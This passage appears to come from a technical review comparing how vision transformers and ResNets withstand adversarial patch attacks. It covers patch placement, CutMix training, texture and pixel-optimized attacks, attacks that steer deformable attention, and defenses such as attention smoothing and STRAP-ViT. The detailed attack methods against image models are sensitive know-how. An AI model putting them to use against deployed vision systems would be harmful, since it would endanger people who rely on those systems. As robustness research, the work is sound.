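ImageNet photos usually have their main object in the middle, which might have caused this pattern. To test this, Gu and colleagues attacked a ResNet on photos with the object in a corner, and the center was still the most vulnerable area. They also attacked a DeiT on photos with the object exactly in the middle, and its vulnerability map remained flat. The contrast therefore seems to come from the networks rather than the photos.

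Their explanation is that pixels in the center can affect more of a ResNet's units. In a 3×3 convolutional layer with padding, for example, an interior value contributes to nine outputs and a corner value to only four. The difference builds up over many layers. A vision transformer compares every tile with every other tile from the first layer on, wherever the tiles are.

Testing a patch in only one position can also distort the comparison. Under the strongest attack that Lovisotto and colleagues ran on each network, ResNet-50 led DeiT-B by 35.9 points with the patch in the corner and by 19.4 with it in the center, almost entirely because ResNet-50 did worse there. A corner test therefore favors ResNets, but moving the patch to the center did not change which of these two networks ranked higher.

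An attacker who can choose the patch's position gains more against a ResNet than against a vision transformer. Fu and colleagues found that choosing the tile by its gradient strengthened the attack on ResNet-50 but weakened it on DeiT-S, which kept 11.70% accuracy with that tile and 7.41% with a random one.

More recent work confirms how much position can matter to a convolutional network. Kimhi, Mendelson and Kimhi (2025), in *Benchmarking Adversarial Patch Selection and Location*, pasted ready-made universal patches at many positions on ImageNet photos. One patch covering 5% of the image fooled ResNet-50 on 39% of photos when placed at random, and on 84% when placed at the best position for each photo. The first version of this benchmark includes only convolutional networks, so it doesn't show whether transformers are less sensitive to position.

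*Seeing Isn't Believing* (Kazoom, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) tested both kinds of network, and its results cast some doubt on the flat map. The study used a generator network to make patches meant to produce a chosen label. Against ViT-B/16, a 32×32 patch succeeded in 96.74% of cases when placed in the center but in 2.66% when placed at random. Against ResNet-50, both rates were about 5%.

These numbers are erratic, though. With a patch four times as large, the success rate against ViT-B/16 rose to 87.91% at random positions but fell to 79.89% in the center. Gu and colleagues also used a different attack, optimizing a new patch for each photo and position. A transformer could be equally vulnerable to such patches at every position and still be more vulnerable to patches from a generator at some positions than at others.

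### When does each network do better?

For the DeiTs and ResNets in these studies, the conditions are roughly as follows:

- **DeiT does better** against published ResNet weights when the attacker changes no more than about a fifth of the pixels in one tile, or changes all of them by no more than about 32/255. These limits are lower when the attacker controls several tiles.
- **ResNet does better** when the attacker can rewrite one or more whole tiles. Its lead is largest with an aligned patch in a corner, and smaller when the patch is in the center or off the grid. DeiT-B and ResNet-152 are an exception, since they are nearly tied with one attacked tile.
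- **The ranking is unsettled** for faint changes when the ResNet has been trained with DeiT's recipe.

A printed sticker has solid, strong colours and does not reliably align with the tiles. The closest condition tested here is Gu and colleagues' unaligned patch. The ResNet still did better than the vision transformer against that patch, though probably by a smaller margin than in the aligned tests.

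## How much of the difference comes from training?

Training explains why some comparisons find transformers more resistant to patches, but not why others find them less resistant. In 2021 a convolutional network, ResNet-50, caught up with the transformer DeiT-S against one type of patch after training on similarly altered photos. But when Gu and colleagues trained both kinds of network the same way and attacked them with patches whose pixels were freely optimized, the transformer still did worse.

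### A 28-point lead that training removes

To make the comparison fairer than in earlier studies, Bai, Mei and colleagues (2021), in *Are Transformers More Robust Than CNNs?*, trained two models of similar size, DeiT-S and ResNet-50, for 100 passes through ImageNet. DeiT-S then classified 76.8% of clean photos correctly, and ResNet-50 classified 76.9% correctly.

At first, each network had its own training recipe. ResNet-50 learned by ordinary gradient descent with momentum, from photos without strong augmentation. DeiT-S used AdamW, an optimizer that adapts the step size to each weight, and three methods of altering the training photos:

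- RandAugment applies randomly chosen edits, such as rotations and colour changes.
- MixUp blends two whole photos, as if one were a transparent overlay, and blends their labels in the same proportion.
- CutMix pastes a rectangle from one photo into another and mixes the labels according to area.

Bai and colleagues attacked both networks with up to four textured patches per photo, covering at most 10% of the image. DeiT-S kept 47.7% accuracy and ResNet-50 only 19.7%. To see whether augmentation had caused the gap, they retrained ResNet-50 with every combination of the three methods:

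| Network and augmentation | No patch | Texture patches |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, none | 76.9% | 19.7% |
| ResNet-50, RandAugment | 77.5% | 24.3% |
| ResNet-50, MixUp | 75.9% | 31.5% |
| ResNet-50, RandAugment and MixUp | 75.7% | 31.7% |
| ResNet-50, MixUp and CutMix | 77.1% | 39.8% |
| ResNet-50, all three | 76.4% | 48.6% |
| ResNet-50, CutMix | 77.2% | 49.1% |
| ResNet-50, RandAugment and CutMix | 76.7% | 52.4% |
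| DeiT-S, all three | 76.8% | 47.7% |

CutMix alone raised ResNet-50's robust accuracy by 29.4 points, more than the original gap. With RandAugment added, ResNet-50 overtook DeiT-S, and it stayed ahead, 34.5% to 28.9%, when the attacker could place ten patches.

The 52.4% slightly overstates ResNet-50's advantage, because it is the best result from eight ResNets, while DeiT-S had only one training recipe. With the same three augmentations, ResNet-50 scores 48.6% and DeiT-S scores 47.7%. Bai and colleagues don't report repeated training runs, so this difference is best treated as a tie.

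They also didn't test a DeiT-S trained without the augmentations, which it needs to avoid overfitting, against patches. Their experiment shows that a ResNet can learn this resistance, but not that DeiT-S learned its own in the same way. Some of DeiT-S's resistance could come from its architecture. When Lee and colleagues trained networks on photos with foreign tiles, the convolutional network improved far more than the transformer, which already handled such tiles well.

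Training did not close every gap. On ImageNet-A, a collection of naturally difficult photos, DeiT-S scored 12.2% and the plain ResNet-50 scored 3.2%. The best augmentations raised ResNet-50 only to 6.3%. Bai and colleagues attribute the transformer's lead on such photos mainly to its architecture.

### How the texture attack works

*PatchAttack* (Yang, Kortylewski and colleagues, 2020) introduced this black-box attack, which needs only the classifier's output scores. It cuts patches from a ready-made dictionary of textures instead of optimizing pixels.

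To build the dictionary, Yang and colleagues ran ImageNet photos through VGG19, a convolutional network, and masked out the regions that mattered little to its prediction. They then measured which of VGG19's features tend to occur together. For two features i and j, the measure is

G_ij = Σ_p F_i(p) F_j(p)

where F_i(p) is the strength of feature i at position p. The sum runs over all positions, so it keeps the texture and discards the layout. A photo of a leopard produces high values for combinations typical of spotted fur, wherever the leopard stands.

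For each of the 1,000 classes, Yang and colleagues grouped these texture measurements into 30 clusters. For each cluster, they started from random noise and adjusted the image until its measurements matched the cluster's. This gave them 30,000 texture images.

A small neural network, trained by reinforcement learning, then chooses the patches. For each one it picks a position in the photo, a texture image, and the place in that texture from which to cut. It pastes the cutting, reads the classifier's scores and receives a reward. For an attack that accepts any wrong label, the reward is

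ln(1 − y)

where y is the probability of the true label. Lowering y from 99% to 50% raises the reward from about −4.6 to −0.7. Over many trials, the network learns to make choices that earn higher rewards. If one patch doesn't cause an error, a new network learns where to add another.

An attacker who optimizes pixels has far more freedom than one who uses Bai and colleagues' texture attack. If their four patches were equal in size, each could cover 2.5% of a photo, or about 35×35 pixels. Optimizing the pixels in a patch that size would let an attacker set 3,675 colour values. In the texture attack, the attacker makes five choices per patch: two coordinates in the photo, one texture and two coordinates in the texture. By the strict definition, texture patches are not adversarial patches, because the attacker can't set their pixels freely.

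The dictionary may also work better against ResNet-50, because it contains the textures that VGG19, another convolutional network, associates with each class. The search adapts to the model it attacks, but it can only choose from those textures. When Yang and colleagues tested the attack on convolutional networks such as ResNet and DenseNet, it succeeded more than 99% of the time. Bai and colleagues' plain ResNet-50 still classified 19.7% of photos correctly, so they probably ran a weaker version of the search.

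### Why CutMix may help

To make a CutMix photo from, say, a dog and a cat, the training program draws a rectangle of random size and position. Inside it, the cat's pixels replace the dog's. If M equals 1 inside the rectangle and 0 elsewhere, and λ is the share of the dog photo that remains, the new image and label are

x = (1 − M) ⊙ x_dog + M ⊙ x_cat

y = λ · dog + (1 − λ) · cat

CutMix combines images using the same formula that applies an adversarial patch, but the pasted region comes from another photo instead of an attacker. A network trained with CutMix has therefore seen many images with a foreign region in them.

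The label sets how much that region should count. Suppose the cat covers 10% of the image and the dog covers the rest. The usual classification loss is then −0.9 ln p(dog) − 0.1 ln p(cat). A network that assigns 99% probability to "cat" and 1% to "dog" has a loss of about 4.15, compared with 0.33 for one that assigns 10% to "cat" and 90% to "dog". Training thus penalizes a network that lets a tenth of the image determine its answer.

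This could matter especially for a ResNet, whose final average doesn't limit how large the values at a few positions can be. CutMix may train it to keep those values moderate. This is an inference from the loss. Bai and colleagues only conjecture briefly that CutMix helps because it introduces occlusion and mixing during training.

A texture patch closely resembles a CutMix rectangle, since it shows the texture of one class in a small part of a photo of another class. This would explain why CutMix helps so much more than RandAugment, which pastes nothing in. It might also explain why adding MixUp to CutMix lowered robust accuracy from 49.1% to 39.8%, since adding MixUp makes pasted rectangles rarer if the program applies only one of the two to each photo.

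The results don't favor the idea that augmentation works by making ResNet-50 rely on shape rather than texture. The ResNet-50 with RandAugment and CutMix was the most robust of the eight models against texture patches. But on Stylized ImageNet, where texture doesn't help identify objects, it scored 7.1%, compared with 8.4% for a version without augmentation. Yang and colleagues likewise found that convolutional networks designed to rely more on shape resisted their attack no better than ordinary ones.

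### Why Bai and Gu reached different results

Gu and colleagues trained their ResNet-50 with DeiT's full recipe, which includes CutMix, and their one-tile patch still fooled DeiT-small twice as often. So both groups equalized augmentation, and one found a tie while the other found a clear disadvantage for the transformer. Differences in training can't explain this disagreement, but differences in the attack can:

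| | Each network with its own recipe | Shared augmentation |
|---|---|---|
| Texture patches | DeiT-S ahead by 28 points (Bai and colleagues) | Level (Bai and colleagues) |
| One freely optimized tile | ResNet-50 ahead by about 18 points (Fu and colleagues) | ResNet-50 ahead by about 31 points (Gu and colleagues) |

ResNet-50 leads in both cells of the bottom row. The increase from 18 to 31 doesn't show that shared training widens the gap, because the two numbers use different measures, robust accuracy and fooling rate.

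The attacker's freedom to choose pixels probably matters most. Texture patches covering up to 10% of the image caused errors on about a third of the photos that Bai and colleagues' best ResNet-50 otherwise got right. Optimized patches covering just four tiles, or 2% of the image, fooled Gu and colleagues' ResNet-50 in 87.2% of cases. CutMix teaches a network to discount ordinary content in the wrong place, but an optimized patch is very different from ordinary content. A dictionary texture is also unlikely to give a transformer's token the unusual key that would attract attention from the whole image.

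Patch placement also differs. The texture attack searches for a good position, which Fu and colleagues found helps an attacker more against ResNets than against DeiTs. Its patches also need not line up with the transformer's tiles. In one version of their paper, Gu and colleagues report that unaligned patches had a fooling rate of 31.2% on ResNet-50, 17 points lower than on DeiT-small. For aligned patches, the gap was 31 points.

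The lack of gradients is a less likely explanation, since Lovisotto and colleagues' random search also used no gradients and still hurt the transformers more than ResNet-50. But their networks were trained differently, which could also have affected the result.

Bai and colleagues conclude that transformers are "no more robust than CNNs" against patches. Their data support this conclusion, which is also compatible with transformers being less robust. They tested their eight ResNets only with the texture attack. Running a white-box patch attack on the same networks would directly measure how much augmentation helps against optimized pixels.

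### Which way did published weights bias Patch-Fool?

Fu and colleagues used published weights, so their DeiTs had been trained with strong augmentation. On clean photos, their ResNet-50 was about as accurate as Bai and colleagues' version without augmentation and more than two percentage points less accurate than the one Gu and colleagues trained with DeiT's recipe. This suggests that Fu and colleagues' ResNet-50 was probably trained with weaker augmentation than their DeiTs.

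If augmentation helps against optimized patches at all, the difference in augmentation favored the transformers, but the ResNets still did better. A shared recipe would probably have left the ResNets with the same lead or a larger one. This is an inference, because Fu and colleagues didn't retrain the ResNets. The training difference matters most for DeiT-B and ResNet-152, which were almost tied with one attacked tile. Better training could have put ResNet-152 ahead.

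However, the bias may have been small. With a randomly chosen tile, Fu and colleagues' attack turned roughly 59% of ResNet-50's correct answers and 91% of DeiT-S's into errors. That gap of 32 points is close to the 31 points Gu and colleagues found with the shared recipe. If DeiT's recipe protected ResNet-50 strongly against optimized pixels, Gu and colleagues' gap should have been larger. The comparison is rough, because their attack was weaker on both networks, but it gives no evidence that augmentation helps as much against optimized pixels as it does against textures.

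### Normalization changes a ResNet too

Two ResNets with otherwise identical layers can differ in robustness. Gu and colleagues tested two changes to ResNet-18 on the small photos of CIFAR-10. Weight standardization adjusts each filter's weights to have an average of zero and a fixed spread. Group normalization rescales the filters' outputs in groups, separately for each image, whereas the usual batch normalization uses statistics from many images.

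The fooling rate was 51.3% with weight standardization alone and 71.1% with both changes. That 20-point difference is about two-thirds as large as the gap between DeiT-small and ResNet-50 under aligned patches. The test used a smaller network and easier photos, so the same difference may not appear on ImageNet. Still, it is large enough that comparing a transformer with one particular ResNet is a poor guide to how it compares with ResNets in general.

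BiT, a large pretrained ResNet that researchers often compare with ViT, uses both changes, while the ordinary ResNet uses neither. BiT also takes images of 480×480 pixels, on which a 16×16 patch covers 0.11% of the area instead of 0.51%. A study that compares ViT with BiT therefore changes normalization and relative patch size as well as architecture. Gu and colleagues avoided these differences by using ordinary ResNets and the same image size for both networks.

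### Does large pretraining help?

ViT-B and DeiT-B have the same architecture but different training, so comparing them gives a rough test of how much training matters. ViT-B was trained on far more photos. In Lovisotto and colleagues' attacks with momentum, it did about 14 points worse than DeiT-B when any wrong label counted as a success for the attacker, but more than 30 points better when the attacker needed a particular wrong label.

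Training can raise or lower a transformer's result by tens of points, depending on the attacker's goal. Pretraining on more photos is not a reliable defense. In the untargeted attack, however, even the better of the two transformers did far worse than ResNet-50.

Studies of newer networks separate the effects of training and architecture less well than Gu and colleagues did. Joshi and colleagues attacked published models with different training histories, and Lee and colleagues tested obstructions rather than attacks. Neither study combines matched training with a white-box patch attack on modern networks. In 2026, Mondal and Jagtap still relied on Bai and colleagues for a matched comparison, which they discussed in relation to whole-image noise.

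### Adversarial training

Each step of adversarial training alters the current images to raise the network's loss, then adjusts the network's weights to lower the loss on those altered images. This is the standard defense against whole-image noise, and small choices in how it is done can determine how well each architecture performs.

Bai and colleagues trained DeiT-S and ResNet-50 this way with changes of up to 4/255 per pixel. Against a strong noise attack, DeiT-S kept 40.32% accuracy and ResNet-50 kept 32.26%. They then replaced ResNet-50's activation function, which sets negative values to zero, with the smoother one that DeiT uses. This raised ResNet-50's accuracy to 40.27%, almost the same as DeiT-S's.

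Sharing the rest of the recipe was much harder. With its usual augmentations at full strength from the start, DeiT-S failed to learn and kept only about 4% accuracy under a weaker noise attack. Introducing the augmentations gradually over the first ten passes through the training data raised this to about 44%. ResNet-50's training collapsed with the AdamW optimizer. Identical training is therefore not always fair, because a recipe that suits one network can make the other's training fail.

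These tests used noise, not patches. Fu and colleagues provide the corresponding test for patches in an appendix. They trained DeiT-Ti and ResNet-18 with a fast version of adversarial training, again with changes of up to 4/255, and then ran Patch-Fool:

| Model | No attack | Noise up to 2/255 | 1 tile | 2 tiles | 4 tiles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT-Ti, ordinary training | 72.02% | 0.08% | 4.01% | 0.12% | 0.00% |
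| ResNet-18, ordinary training | 71.78% | 0.00% | 12.66% | 2.60% | 0.12% |
| DeiT-Ti, adversarial training | 66.35% | 41.83% | 22.48% | 6.25% | 0.72% |
| ResNet-18, adversarial training | 60.13% | 37.18% | 23.48% | 11.58% | 2.69% |

Training on faint noise helped both networks against patches, even though the patches looked nothing like the noise. After this training, ResNet-18's lead shrank from almost 9 percentage points to 1 (25 of 2,500 photos) with one attacked tile, but grew from 2.5 to 5.3 with two.

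Even the near-tie with one tile is partly due to ResNet-18's larger loss of clean accuracy. Of the photos that each network classified correctly without an attack, ResNet-18 still got about 39% right under attack and DeiT-Ti about 34%. As before adversarial training, the transformer was more robust than ResNet-18 against faint noise but less robust against patches.

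## Which changes to the transformer reduce the weakness?

Restricting or removing attention seems to help. Gu and colleagues found that Swin, which confines attention to small windows, and MLP-Mixer, which has no attention, were about as robust to patches as convolutional networks. This supports the idea that attention is the weak point, but both designs differ from a plain transformer in other ways. Stronger or better-targeted attacks have defeated other modified transformers, and the defenses that act on attention or tokens have hardly been tested against attackers who know about them.

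### Tiles without attention

Gu and colleagues trained several more architectures and attacked them with the same kind of one-tile patch. The attack succeeded against MLP-Mixer in 31.36% of cases, compared with 30.6% for ResNet-50 and 61.5% for DeiT-small.

This is evidence against a simple alternative to the attention explanation, that transformers are fragile because a 16×16 patch can exactly fill one of their tiles. In MLP-Mixer, the attacker also controls a whole token but has no attention weights to manipulate.

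The two models in this comparison also differ in size and in how they combine tokens to choose a label. The Mixer was the Base size, which is larger than DeiT-S, and size can affect robustness. Under Fu and colleagues' one-tile attack, DeiT-B kept 22% accuracy and DeiT-S only 6%. MLP-Mixer also has no class token and instead averages all its tokens at the end, much as a ResNet averages its final grid. In DeiT, the patch only has to corrupt the class token to change the label, and Lovisotto and colleagues' attack on DeiT-B worked better when it targeted only that token's attention. Testing a DeiT that averages its final tokens instead of using a class token would show how much this difference matters.

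LeViT, a hybrid that starts with convolutions and continues with attention, was between the two groups in robustness. This could be because attention does the harm, or because the convolutions protect the network by blending neighbouring pixels before attention begins, so that the attacker can no longer set a single token precisely. LeViT also drops the class token.

### Attention in windows

Swin starts with tiles of 4×4 pixels, and each token attends only to the 49 tokens in its own 7×7 window. Between stages, the network merges each group of four neighbouring tokens into one, so a window covers more and more of the photo. For a 224×224 photo, the stages look like this:

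| Stage | Area per token | Tokens | Windows | Share of tokens in one window |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4×4 pixels | 3,136 | 64 | 1.6% |
| 2 | 8×8 pixels | 784 | 16 | 6.3% |
| 3 | 16×16 pixels | 196 | 4 | 25% |
| 4 | 32×32 pixels | 49 | 1 | 100% |

In Swin's first layer, a patch that lies inside one window can directly affect only 49 of the 3,136 tokens, whereas in a ViT it can directly affect every token. Every second layer shifts the windows by about half their width, so the patch's effect can spread to neighbouring windows, but it takes several layers to spread far. Gu and colleagues conjecture that Swin does well because attention stays local and the shifts keep changing which tokens the patch interacts with.

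Swin's windows limit a patch's reach, but that limit is gone by the last stage. They also do not make it any harder for the patch to capture attention. With 48 competing tokens instead of 196, one token gets half of the attention at a logit of 3.9 instead of 5.3. A 16×16 patch can also cover 16 of Swin's small tiles. If all 16 lie in the same window and the other 33 tokens have logits of 0, the patch gets half of the attention at a logit of 0.7.

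Several other features of Swin could explain its result:

- Each tile holds only 48 numbers instead of 768, which gives the attacker less control over any one token.
- Swin has no class token. Like MLP-Mixer, it averages the final tokens.
- The attack may have been too weak, since it used plain gradient steps without momentum.

The last point can't be the full explanation, because the same plain steps were enough to expose DeiT's weakness. To isolate the effect of windowed attention, one would have to train Swin with global attention, or DeiT with windowed attention, and change nothing else. *STRAP-ViT* asserts that Swin remains vulnerable where windows meet, but reports no experiment that tests this.

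### A stronger attack nearly erases the ranking

Croce and Hein (2022), in *On the interplay of adversarial robustness and architecture components*, tested XCiT-S, a transformer that changes attention in another way. It computes attention between the channels of its tokens (the entries of the vectors) rather than between the tokens. Tiles exchange information directly through small convolutions, so most of the network has no tile-to-tile attention weight for a patch to capture. A class token attends to the tiles in the usual way only near the end of the network.

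The attack was also much more thorough than earlier ones. It tried a 16×16 patch at 196 positions aligned with the tiles and at 169 positions centered on the corners where four tiles meet. At each position it ran 20 steps of APGD, a gradient method that uses momentum and adjusts its own step size, to raise the margin loss, which is the highest wrong-class score minus the true-class score. It then ran another 480 steps at the most promising fifth of each kind of position.

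On 1,000 ImageNet photos, the ordinarily trained networks had these robust accuracies when the attacker could use the best patch of either kind:

| Network | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| XCiT-S | 4.1% |
| ResNet-50 | 1.2% |
| DeiT-S | 0.0% |

Fu and colleagues had measured 24.00% for ResNet-50 and 6.25% for DeiT-S with a patch of the same size. The photos were different, but that can't plausibly explain ResNet-50's drop from 24% to 1.2%. Its lead over DeiT-S shrinks to 12 photos in 1,000, mostly because both networks have almost no accuracy left. Croce and Hein conclude that transformer-based networks are not necessarily more vulnerable, since XCiT-S did best. That is fair, but XCiT-S beat ResNet-50 by only 29 photos and still failed on 96% of them all, so it is not robust in any useful sense.

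The same attack also reduced DeiT-B's accuracy to 0% with the patch fixed in the top-left corner, where Lovisotto and colleagues had measured 13.1%. Croce and Hein don't report a figure for ResNet-50 at that position, so the gap between the two networks there is unknown.

Alignment mattered less than in Gu and colleagues' tests. Aligned patches raised DeiT-S's loss much more than unaligned ones, but both kinds reduced its accuracy to zero. Against XCiT-S, unaligned patches were slightly more effective, leaving it with 4.9% accuracy, compared with 6.7% for aligned ones.

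These results also weaken the conclusions one can draw from Swin and MLP-Mixer. Gu and colleagues found them about as robust as ResNets, but under a weaker attack that apparently averaged over all positions. Under an attack like Croce and Hein's, a model as robust as a ResNet could have an accuracy close to zero.

### Components that help after adversarial training

Adversarial training leaves more accuracy to compare. Croce and Hein ran the same patch attack on networks that had trained on faint noise of up to 4/255 per pixel:

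| Network | No attack | Noise up to 4/255 | One 16×16 patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 from Bai and colleagues | 68.2% | 36.7% | 14.5% |
| DeiT-S from Bai and colleagues | 66.4% | 35.6% | 21.4% |
| XCiT-S | 72.8% | 41.7% | 18.7% |
| ResNet-50, retrained | 68.9% | 36.7% | 16.3% |
| ResNet-50, modified | 69.9% | 44.0% | 17.1% |
| ConvNeXt-T | 70.7% | 46.2% | 21.9% |

Here the plain transformer resists patches better than either ResNet-50, the reverse of the usual order. Fu and colleagues found ResNet-18 still slightly ahead of DeiT-Ti after similar training, so the order may depend on the size of the networks or the details of their training. ConvNeXt-T, a convolutional network, resists patches as well as DeiT-S.

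The modified ResNet-50 is the most informative row. Its first layer cuts the image into non-overlapping squares, as a transformer does, and it uses "depth-wise" convolutions, which process each channel separately. Together, these changes raised accuracy under noise by more than 7 percentage points but accuracy under patches by only 0.8 points, or 8 photos. A component that helps against faint noise may do almost nothing against patches. The squares didn't reduce accuracy, which adds to the evidence from MLP-Mixer that cutting up the image is not what makes transformers fragile.

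ConvNeXt-T gains another 4.8 points against patches. Croce and Hein tracked the steps from ResNet to ConvNeXt one at a time, but that experiment measured robustness only to whole-image noise, so it is unknown which of the later steps helped against patches.

### Sparse attention that an attacker can steer

If Swin is safer because each token attends to fewer others, then deformable attention should be safer still. In this design, each query takes information from a handful of positions, for example four. A small learned module computes these positions, and the weight of each, from the query's own vector. The output for query q is

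Σ_h W_h Σ_k A_hqk W′_h x(p_q + Δp_hqk)

where h runs over the heads and k over the few positions. The query has a reference point p_q, and Δp is a pointer, an offset from that point. The weight A determines how much the feature x at the resulting position counts, and the two W matrices are learned projections. Nothing in the formula compares a query with a key, so a patch cannot attract attention by giving its token a key that matches every query.

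The pointers can themselves be attacked. In *Adversarial Attention Deficit*, Alam, Tarchoun and colleagues (2025) moved them with a white-box attack, which they had first described in a preprint, *Attention Deficit is Ordered! Fooling Deformable Vision Transformers with Collaborative Adversarial Patches* (2023). The attack is most effective when it uses two kinds of patch. A source patch directs the queries to a target patch by minimizing the squared distance between the pointers and the target patch's chosen location, and by raising the weights of those pointers. The target patch maximizes the detector's loss.

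Alam and colleagues tested the attack on Deformable DETR, an object detector, with photos from COCO, a standard detection dataset. They optimized the patches on 360 images and evaluated them on 40. The usual score for detectors is average precision, which rewards finding the right objects in the right places without false alarms. Deformable DETR scores 50% without an attack. The supplement to *Adversarial Attention Deficit* reports these scores for different placements of the patches:

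| Attack | Evenly spaced patches | Randomly placed patches |
|---|---|---|
| Older attack on ordinary attention | 40.5% | 49.0% |
| Pull pointers toward the targets | 5.5% | 22.1% |
| Push pointers away from the targets | 3.2% | 12.7% |
| One kind of patch that pulls pointers and raises the detector's loss | 0.4% | 1.9% |
| Separate source and target patches | 0.1% | 0.3% |

The older attack is mainly Attention-Fool, with elements of Patch-Fool. Had the researchers stopped there, Deformable DETR would have looked almost immune.

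The two attacks that only move pointers and raise attention weights are good evidence that redirecting attention does real harm. They never use the detector's loss, yet they removed most of its precision when the patches were evenly spaced. The detector's convolutional layers may still explain part of the damage, because a patch could act on them before any attention takes place, and moving the pointers may also have corrupted the convolutional features.

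The attack also worked on MVDeTr, which combines seven camera views to locate pedestrians. Two 32×32 patches in every view, about 0.2% of the pixels, reduced its detection accuracy to zero. When larger patches covered the same total number of pixels in only one view, accuracy was still 63.7%.

None of these tests includes a purely convolutional detector, so they can't show whether deformable attention is better or worse than no attention. They do show that sparse attention alone doesn't make a model safe. Swin's windows have fixed boundaries, but a deformable model chooses the few positions it attends to based on the image, so an attacker can influence that choice.

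### Smoothing the attention weights

Instead of restricting where a token can look, Gu and colleagues made its attention less concentrated. Their method, Smoothed Attention, divides every attention logit by a temperature T greater than 1 before the softmax:

weight of tile j = e^(z_j / T) / Σ_k e^(z_k / T)

In the earlier example with 197 tokens, a patch with a logit of 10 gets 99% of the attention. At T = 2, it gets 43%. The same division also weakens attention to useful tiles, as these weights for a single tile show, with all other logits at 0:

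| Logit of the tile | T = 1 | T = 2 | T = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 (a patch) | 99.1% | 43.1% | 5.9% |
| 4 (a tile that shows the object) | 21.8% | 3.6% | 1.4% |

Raising T from 1 to 2 cuts the patch's weight to a little less than half, but the useful tile's weight to a sixth. Smoothing doesn't always bring an attacked token closer to its clean version, although Gu and colleagues state, as an inequality, that it does. If the patch attracts no attention, the token is already close to its clean version, and smoothing only moves it away.

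They report that smoothing made ViT more robust at several temperatures and rarely lowered clean accuracy. It also helped DeiT and LeViT, but helped Swin very little. The paper shows the size of the gains only in a chart.

More importantly, the paper doesn't say whether new patches were optimized against the smoothed model. If the test reused patches made for the original model, it gives little evidence of how well the defense works against an attacker who knows about it. Changing every attention layer could disrupt those patches, much as moving them by one pixel does.

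An attacker who knows T can aim for a larger logit. At T = 2, a logit of 20 gets the same 99% as a logit of 10 at T = 1. Limits on pixel values may sometimes prevent this, but smoothing could also make the attacker's search easier. Jain and Dutta had to shrink the attention logits to strengthen their noise attack, and Smoothed Attention already shrinks them.

Gu and colleagues treat the gain from smoothing as confirmation that attention causes the vulnerability. However, they did not test smoothing against an attack that adapts to it, so this experiment is weaker support than their comparison with MLP-Mixer, where they attacked the network itself, as they usually did.

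### Training attention to spread out

Attention can also concentrate too much without an attacker. Guo, Stutz and Schiele (2023), in *Robustifying Token Attention for Vision Transformers*, found that in several transformers nearly all tokens attend to the same few tiles, which they call "token overfocusing". When they added ordinary noise to a photo, the set of tiles could change completely. They reduce overfocusing with two changes to training and architecture.

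Token-aware Average Pooling averages each token with its neighbours before attention. For each token, a small module sets the spacing between the averaged neighbours or leaves the token unchanged.

The Attention Diversification Loss penalizes tokens for attending to the same places. For each token, it sets the small attention weights to zero and computes the cosine similarity between the resulting vector and the average vector over all tokens. The similarity is 1, the worst possible value, if every token attends only to the same tile, and 1/√196, or about 0.07, if each of 196 tokens attends only to itself.

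The first of these patterns is exactly what a successful patch attack on attention would produce, so the loss looks relevant to patches. But Guo and colleagues tested it on natural difficulties. These are the results on ImageNet-C, a set of photos with noise, blur, bad weather and similar damage, where a lower corruption error is better:

| Network | Original error | With both changes |
|---|---|---|
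| DeiT-B | 48.5% | 46.6% |
| Swin-B | 54.4% | 51.9% |
| RVT-B | 46.8% | 44.7% |
| FAN-B-Hybrid | 46.1% | 43.7% |

RVT and FAN are transformers that their designers had already built for robustness. All four networks also became slightly more accurate on clean photos.

The main experiments don't test adversarial patches, so they also don't test an attacker who knows the defense. Plain DeiT already did better than ResNet on naturally corrupted tiles but worse on optimized ones, so an improvement on corruptions doesn't show that a model will resist attacks better. The loss only discourages concentration on the training images and doesn't cap the logit that a tile can reach when an attacker designs its pixels.

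The pooling could make these networks either more or less vulnerable to patches. If each token becomes the average of a 3×3 block of tiles, an adversarial tile makes up only a ninth of its own token, but also a ninth of each of the eight neighbouring tokens. A white-box patch attack would be a straightforward way to test the effect.

### Finding and damaging the patch's tokens

*STRAP-ViT* (2026) leaves the attention mechanism as it is and tries to disarm the hostile tokens before they reach it. The method needs no retraining, and works as follows:

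1. Before the first attention layer, a softmax over each token's entries turns them into positive numbers that add up to 1.
2. The defense compares this distribution with the average one for the same position in clean images. Its measure is the square root of the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions and grows as they differ.
3. It selects the most unusual tokens, typically two, four or eight of them.
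4. It changes each selected token with a random choice of three operations, in random order. One caps the token's length, one shrinks and shifts the token, and one applies another softmax.
5. The remaining layers process the changed tokens together with the untouched ones.

The second softmax alone nearly erases a token, because it turns the token's 768 entries into positive numbers that add up to 1, so they average only 0.0013. When the defense uses this operation, it effectively deletes a few suspicious tiles, and transformers tolerate such deletions well.

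The experiments used ViT-B/16 and DINOv2, on ImageNet and on Caltech-101, a smaller collection of object photos. For ViT-B/16 on ImageNet, accuracy was:

| Attack | No defense | With the defense |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80.5% | 80.1% |
| Brown and colleagues' patch, 40×40 pixels | 3.6% | 78.8% |
| *LaVAN*, 40×40 pixels | 7.4% | 79.2% |
| GDPA, which generates patches with a network, 40×40 pixels | 31.9% | 77.2% |
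| GDPA, 50×50 pixels | 12.9% | 76.1% |

If these figures are right, the defense undoes almost all of the damage from patches that cover 3% to 5% of the image, but there are reasons for caution. One top-5 accuracy in the paper is 100.3%, which is impossible. The results for RP2, an attack with several patches per photo, match those for GDPA to the last digit in three of its four settings, on both datasets. The defense is meant to transform at least half of the patch, but two 16×16 tiles can cover at most 32% of a 40×40 patch, the smallest single patch in the tests.

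The attacks in the table weren't designed to overcome the defense. *STRAP-ViT* also describes an adaptive attack, in which the attacker knows the defense. The attacker keeps the patch's divergence below the highest value found in the clean image and optimizes the patch to survive all three operations. Under this attack, accuracy fell by no more than 15% from the clean baseline. This is a more serious test than smoothing or diversified attention received, but the paper gives no table of results and doesn't specify the model, patch size or number of optimization steps.

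The adaptive attack was also designed only to hide. An attacker could instead make a few tokens conspicuous to divert the defense to them. *Adversarial Decoys* (Marchiori Pietrosanti, Rossolini and Buttazzo, 2026) uses this idea against defenses that suppress tokens with abnormally high attention. Its decoys are separately optimized patches that draw the transformer's attention, and therefore the defense, to tokens the attacker chooses.

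*STRAP-ViT* examines the content of tokens rather than attention, so these decoys may not work against it. But a version that transforms a fixed number of tokens has the same kind of weakness. An aligned 48×48 patch covers nine tiles, so if the defense transforms the two most unusual ones, the attacker can sacrifice those two and still control the other seven.

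## Does the comparison hold for transferred and printed patches, other tasks and newer models?

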